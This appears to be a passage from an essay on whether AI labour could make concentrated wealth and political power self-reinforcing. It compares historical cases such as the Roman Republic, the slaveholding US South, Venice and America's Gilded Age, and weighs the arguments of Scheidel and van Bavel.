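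Rapid change could weaken all of these habits. 80,000 Hours warns that AI might change society so quickly that elections every few years would have little influence on the changes. Parties and unions took decades to grow in the nineteenth century, and voters would need to pass new protections while governments still depended on their cooperation.

One protection is a law requiring human cooperation even for work that AI could do alone. Jury trials already work in a similar way. A judge could decide most criminal cases alone, but in many countries the state can't convict someone of a serious crime unless ordinary citizens agree. Legislators could similarly require several people to approve arrests, the freezing of bank accounts or the use of force, and protect anyone who refused. Such rules would make government slower and more expensive, so officials who feared falling behind another country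 would be tempted to drop them. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

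## What earlier concentrations of wealth and power show

Rome once had a law that made rich landowners employ free workers, according to Appian's *The Civil Wars* (Ancient History Sourcebook). Wealthy Romans had taken over most of the unassigned land that the state had won in war, and they farmed it with slaves because the army could call up free labourers. The law barred anyone from holding more than about 300 acres and required landholders to employ a set number of free men to watch for violations and report them. Most landowners ignored it, and a few pretended to obey by signing land over to relatives.

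The same four questions apply to Rome, the slaveholding American South, Venice and America's Gilded Age. How did money buy labour, how did wealth buy power, how did power add to wealth, and what stopped or broke the loop?

### Rome, where the rich owned the workers

Slave societies come closest to an economy in which money buys labour outright. An owner paid once for a lifetime of work and had no reason to fear the worker's vote. Some owners used slaves for skilled work too. Plutarch's *Life of Crassus* describes how Marcus Crassus, a politician of the first century BC, bought more than 500 slaves who were architects and builders. When a house caught fire, he bought it and the houses next to it cheaply from their frightened owners. He also owned readers, secretaries, silversmiths and stewards, and supervised their training himself. His fortune grew from 300 talents to 7,100.

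Crassus turned money into influence by lending it. He charged his friends no interest but made them repay on time. When creditors tried to stop Julius Caesar from leaving for a post in Spain, Crassus guaranteed 830 talents of the debt, equal to almost 12% of his later fortune. Political connections also made Crassus richer. After the general Sulla seized Rome and had opponents killed, Crassus bought up their estates at low prices. The sums come from Plutarch, who wrote about 150 years later and disapproved of Crassus's greed, so they are rough at best.

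Ordinary citizens were meanwhile losing the leverage that came from paying tax. Until 167 BC, their taxes funded Rome's wars, which gave them some say over those wars. In 253 BC, during the first war against Carthage, voters stopped paying for new fleets, according to BMCR's *Power and Public Finance at Rome, 264-49 BCE* (2017), a review of a book by the historian James Tan. The profits of conquest then made the tax unnecessary, much as oil revenue does for some governments today. In *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History* (2011), Tan argues that untaxed citizens could no longer stop aristocrats from enriching themselves at the state's expense. Eventually the resources of a few men could overwhelm those of public institutions. Tan's figures for private fortunes come from anecdotes, though the reviewer finds the overall picture convincing.

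In 133 BC Tiberius Gracchus, an elected tribune, tried to enforce the old limit on landholding and give the surplus to the poor. The assembly passed his law, but only after he persuaded it to remove another tribune who had vetoed the vote. When he stood for a second term, a group of senators and their supporters beat him and many of his followers to death. The commission set up to divide the land was delayed by lawsuits over old boundaries and missing deeds.

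Although the rich could defeat a reformer, they couldn't restrain one another. Commanders with private fortunes and loyal armies competed for power in a series of civil wars, which destroyed the Republic and made Augustus sole ruler, but didn't spread power beyond the rich.

### The US South, where owning people brought votes

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) reports that enslaved people made up about half of the South's wealth on the eve of the American Civil War, although only 21% of white households there owned anyone. Owners also borrowed against the people they held. Among more than 8,000 mortgages from three Southern states, those with enslaved people as collateral raised 63% of the capital.

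Owning people also increased the South's formal power. Under the Constitution's three-fifths clause, five enslaved people counted as three residents when Congress divided seats in the House of Representatives among the states, and those seats helped determine each state's votes for president. Suppose two states each had a million free residents, and one also held 500,000 people in slavery. The state with slavery would count as having 1.3 million residents and get about 30% more House seats, although the enslaved people could not vote. Without the extra electoral votes that the clause gave Southern states, John Adams would probably have beaten Thomas Jefferson in the presidential election of 1800. A buyer of AI labour gains no votes, so in this respect the first link, from wealth to power, was stronger in the South than it is with AI labour.

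Southern politicians used their power in Congress to protect slaveholders' property. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help capture people who had escaped, and the Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 let settlers decide whether to allow slavery in territories where Congress had banned it. The price of enslaved people more than doubled during the 1850s, though rising demand for cotton probably explains more of the increase than politics does.

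This loop ended only with the Civil War. Emancipation wiped out all the wealth that Southerners held in enslaved people, and owners received no compensation except in the District of Columbia. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

### What the slaveholders' families kept

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021) used census records to compare white Southern families that had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Families that had held a larger share in enslaved people lost more wealth by 1870. The study reports that their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other families by 1900, and that their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

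Business skill doesn't seem to explain the recovery. The recovery was similar in cities, where the comparison families often owned shops or factories and were presumably just as skilled in business. Marriage may have helped more. Slaveholders' sons often married into other former slaveholding families that had lost less, which could have given them access to capital and office jobs. Most families had also kept their land, because plans to divide up Confederate estates had failed by 1866.

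The study compares rich families with one another in a region that had become poorer. By 1870 Southerners had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, and about a quarter of that loss still affected their sons in 1900. The former slaveholders regained their rank within the South, but not all the wealth they had lost because of the war.

In the growth condition, families pushed below their usual wealth climb back only if the multiplier is below 1, so the recovery is poor evidence that leads are self-reinforcing. It is better evidence that land, marriages and connections can preserve families' ranking through an enormous shock.

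Former slaveholders also faced a loss of formal power when Black men gained the vote. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how an elite can make up for such a loss by investing in de facto power, for example through lobbying, bribery or armed force. Suppose landowners need 100 units of influence to keep wages low, and holding office gives them 60, so they buy the other 40. If they lose office, they have to buy all 100, which is still worthwhile if low wages are worth more to them than the 100 units cost. The country then holds elections but keeps the economic rules the elite prefers, a pattern the paper calls "captured democracy".

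Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, use the US South as an example of economic institutions that outlasted a change in political institutions. After the Civil War, Southern states passed vagrancy laws and laws against luring away another employer's workers, which made it harder for freed people to leave for better pay. White Southerners used violence and fraud to keep Black men from voting, and from 1890 they added poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Because each freed person now counted in full towards House seats, the white voters who excluded them had more weight in Congress than the three-fifths clause had given them.

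Planters tried hard to restore what they had lost, but they could not recover all of it. The new laws never fully stopped workers from moving, so planters still had to pay more for labour than they had under slavery.

### Where the comparison with slavery fails

Enslaved people slowed their work, fled and fought back. Plutarch describes how 78 gladiators escaped from a school at Capua in southern Italy, armed with kitchen cleavers and spits. Herdsmen and shepherds joined them, and under Spartacus they defeated several Roman forces before the Senate put Crassus in charge of the war. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side and about 180,000 Black soldiers served in its army, which helped to break the self-reinforcing concentration of wealth and power that had depended on enslaved labour.

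Slaveholders therefore needed patrols, courts and armies, which depended on the cooperation of free citizens who owned no slaves. Owners of AI labour might need much less of this. Today they don't need guards to stop AI systems from running away, though whether such systems could one day act against their owners is an open question.

Another difference is that Southern slaveholders grew richer as the price of enslaved people rose, whereas AI labour has been getting cheaper and AI chips lose value quickly. AI labour may be very useful to wealthy people, but the machines that supply it are a poor store of wealth.

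### Venice, where trade opened politics and rich families closed it

Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* describes how foreign trade first spread power in Venice and later concentrated it. In 1032, merchants who had grown rich in the eastern Mediterranean stopped the office of doge, the city's ruler, from passing from father to son. In 1172 they established a parliament, later known as the Great Council.

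Under a contract called the *colleganza*, one merchant stayed at home and provided the capital, while another sailed with the goods and usually kept a quarter of the profit. A traveller with no savings could get rich this way and then pay for other people's voyages. If an AI system did the work instead, no worker would earn a share of the profit, so this route from labour to wealth would disappear.

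Success in trade could bring a seat on the Great Council, and families rose and fell quickly. Puga and Trefler collected 8,178 names from membership lists between 1261 and 1296. In the 1260s, 21 families held half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 50 new families held 13% of the seats, and 47 of the original 162 families had none. The Falier family, which had already produced two doges, fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

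The established families responded by closing the council to newcomers. After four failed attempts, they won a vote in February 1297 that made election easy for recent members and difficult for others. From 1323, only men whose fathers and grandfathers had been members could join. The share of families dropping out of the council each year fell from about 1.2% before the closure to 0.14% afterwards. At the earlier rate, half the families would have gone in under 60 years; at the later rate, it would have taken almost 500.

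Council members then used their political power to keep the best trade for themselves. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their own assessed wealth. The state also took over the galleys, the fast ships that carried silk and spices, and let only nobles bid to operate them. Commoners had taken part in 51% of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241 to 1261, but they appear in only one of the 34 that survive from 1324 to 1342. By 1506 galley operators were colluding to lower the price of wool in Valencia and raise it in Venice.

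These contracts are an incomplete record, with none surviving from 1262 to 1309. But commoners' participation also fell from 16% to 3% in the papers of a single notary who worked both before and after 1324, so a change in which notaries' papers survived is unlikely to explain the drop. Commoners did keep trading bulk goods on less profitable routes.

Rebels tried to reverse the closing of the council by force in 1300 and 1310, although some historians blame the revolts on personal grudges or clan feuds. In Puga and Trefler's model, a revolt succeeds if the people it would benefit are together stronger than the insiders. Each insider counts for more than an outsider because insiders control the state's forces. Suppose one insider is as strong as three outsiders. If 10% of the population are insiders and 40% are merchants who have lost their chance of a seat, a revolt wins by 40 to 30. If trade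 enriches more families, so that 15% are insiders and 35% are excluded merchants, it loses by 35 to 45. AI that strengthened the police could also make a revolt fail, even if the number of insiders stayed the same.

Restricting trade would hurt many more people than closing the council did, so the insiders first needed more allies. By 1323 they had brought in 107 families that had held no seats in the mid-1290s, and the council had more than doubled in size. They had also created the Council of Ten, a secretive security body that soon had its own police force. Most of the new families never became powerful, and many nobles ended up poor. But poor nobles could still vote, and used their votes to reserve government jobs for themselves.

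Nothing inside Venice broke this loop. Mostly the same families dominated the nobility in the 1400s and 1500s, and nobles ruled until Napoleon's army arrived in 1797.

### The Gilded Age and its reforms

American industrialists of the late nineteenth century needed workers, who could refuse to work. When steelworkers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, resisted a pay cut in 1892, Andrew Carnegie's company hired 300 armed guards from the Pinkerton detective agency. The workers fought them off, and the company could not hire enough strikebreakers to win until the governor sent the state militia.

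The rich had several ways to influence that government. State legislators chose US senators, so a candidate could get a seat by bribing a few dozen people. William Clark, a Montana copper magnate, resigned from the Senate in 1900 after an investigation into bribes paid on his behalf, and Montana's legislature elected him again the next year. In 1896, William McKinley's presidential campaign raised roughly $3.5 million, much of it from companies and several times what his opponent had. Government in turn protected industrial fortunes. Tariffs kept out foreign rivals, federal courts issued orders against strikes, and in 1895 the Supreme Court struck down an income tax.

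Within twenty years, reformers had changed the rules on campaign money, taxes and Senate elections. Congress banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns in 1907. In 1913 the states ratified two constitutional amendments, one allowing a federal income tax and the other giving voters the right to elect senators directly.

Scandal helped to make this possible. In 1905 a New York investigation revealed that life insurance companies had given policyholders' money to Republican campaigns without the savers' knowledge. Regional interests mattered too, since many farmers in the South and West expected an income tax to fall mainly on the rich north-east. By 1912 more than half the states had found ways to let voters choose senators in practice, and senators who owed their seats to voters had less reason to defend the old system. Workers also had leverage because the country needed their labour.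 When coal miners went on strike in 1902, President Theodore Roosevelt prepared to have the army run the mines instead of breaking the strike, and the miners won a 10% raise.

Some opponents of reform miscalculated. In 1909 Senator Nelson Aldrich and other conservatives supported the income tax amendment to prevent an immediate tax bill, expecting that too few states would ratify it.

The reforms did little at first to reduce concentration. The top income tax rate in 1913 was only 7%. No agency enforced the 1907 ban, and rich individuals could still give as much as they liked. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest 0.1% of American families held almost a quarter of the country's wealth in 1929, and that their share didn't reach its low of about 7% until the late 1970s, after the Great Depression, the Second World War and decades of high taxes.

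But the reforms gave later governments a legal basis for taxing income. Without the Sixteenth Amendment, the very high income taxes of the two world wars would have faced the same constitutional challenge as the income tax struck down in 1895. Peaceful politics had made the wartime taxes possible, although crises explain much of their timing and size.

### Does it take a catastrophe?

Walter Scheidel, a historian of ancient Rome, argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only four forces have ever reduced inequality on a large scale: mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague. Drago and Laine's doubts about deliberate levelling draw on such history. After Rome fell, Western Europe did not become as unequal again for more than a thousand years, according to RANE Worldview's *The Price We Pay for Better Living* (2017). The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's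 people in the 1340s and 1350s.

The plague reduced inequality mainly by making workers scarce, so survivors could demand higher wages. AI labour would work in the opposite direction, by adding workers. Scarcity wasn't always enough to help workers. English landowners passed laws to hold wages down, but many workers got around them by moving to better employers. In much of eastern Europe, landowners later tied peasants to the land, which took away most of their bargaining power.

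Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, finds Scheidel's evidence impressive but criticises how the book uses it. Scheidel gives many examples of shocks followed by greater equality, but doesn't systematically test whether societies without shocks stayed unequal or whether shocks consistently reduced inequality. Some cases fit his argument badly. Inequality fell sharply in Portugal during the Second World War, although the country largely escaped the violence, and it fell for a time in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s without any recent catastrophe. Hoyer also suggests that education, welfare spending, debt relief and democratic reforms might together, over a long period, reduce inequality in a way that none of them does alone.

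Sweden is another difficult case because it stayed neutral in both world wars and became one of the world's most equal countries by democratic means. Scheidel replies that preparing for war raised Swedish taxes, which helped make the welfare state possible. LSE's *Book Review* (2018) objects that this kind of explanation leaves no room for peaceful levelling through democratic policy, and cites contrary research by Erik Bengtsson and colleagues. If a neutral country's preparations for war count as a violent shock, hardly any rich country of the twentieth century could be a counterexample.

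Even if Scheidel is right, his claim is about very large reductions in inequality. Stopping a lead from growing takes a much smaller change. Under the growth condition, a society with a multiplier of 1.02 could stop the growth by changing ab or d by just over 0.02. An enforced limit on donations or a modest tax might be enough.

### When market elites capture the state

The Dutch historian Bas van Bavel describes a slower process in *The Invisible Hand?* (2016). He studies Iraq in the early Middle Ages, the cities of central and northern Italy, and the Low Countries, then extends the argument to England and the United States. In his account, the cycle begins when ordinary people win freedom and a fairly equal share of property, often through revolts. Markets for land, labour and capital then develop, and the economy grows. Over generations, a small group accumulates much of the land and financial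 wealth. Its members lend to the state, take public office and change the rules of the market in their favour. They put more of their money into finance and government debt and less into production, and growth slows.

Venice fits the early part of this cycle better than the end. Open trade created fortunes, whose owners later closed that trade to others. Shipping declined in importance after a few families had monopolised the galleys, but Venetian industry expanded and was the main driver of the economy by the mid-1500s. Although an elite had captured the state and its most profitable trade, the city grew in other ways for some two hundred years.

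Van Bavel has only a handful of cases. Wars, plagues and new trade routes could also have slowed growth in Iraq, Italy and the Low Countries over several centuries, so the effect of elites is hard to isolate. England is an awkward case for his argument because it industrialised when a small landed elite already owned much of the country and dominated Parliament.

His mechanism also includes a limit on elites that AI might remove. When an elite shuts most people out of good work and investment, the economy loses what those people would have contributed, and the elite eventually rules a poorer country. If AI supplied most of the work and a few owners supplied most of the capital, the elite would lose much less by excluding everyone else.

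### The four cases side by side

| Case | How money bought labour | How wealth bought power | How power added to wealth | What stopped or broke the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late Roman Republic | Slaves, some highly skilled | Loans, gifts and private armies | Public land, profits of conquest, seized estates | Civil wars, followed by one-man rule |
| US South | Enslaved people held as property | Extra seats in Congress, and later violence and voting restrictions | Protection of slavery, and later laws that held wages down | War ended slavery, but elite families recovered |
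| Venice | Contracts that shared the profit | Council seats for successful merchants | Exclusive access to the best trade | Nothing internal, then conquest in 1797 |
| US Gilded Age | Wages, with guards and troops against strikers | Campaign money and bribes | Tariffs, court rulings and low taxes | Reforms, then depression, war and high taxes |

All four are famous because wealth and power became very concentrated, which makes them a biased sample. Plutarch wrote a life of Crassus, for example, but not of a moneylender who went bankrupt after backing the wrong politician. Suppose a hundred families gain an early lead and ninety lose it within two generations. If historians write mostly about the other ten, wealth and power will seem to reinforce each other in nearly every case, even though most leads faded.

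Scheidel's argument may have a similar bias, because a plague is much easier to find in the records than fifty years of small tax increases. The Venetian council lists are unusually useful here, since clerks wrote down everyone who held a seat, whatever happened to them later. In the 1260s the Dauro family had 1% of the seats, more than all but 28 other families, but thirty years later it had none.
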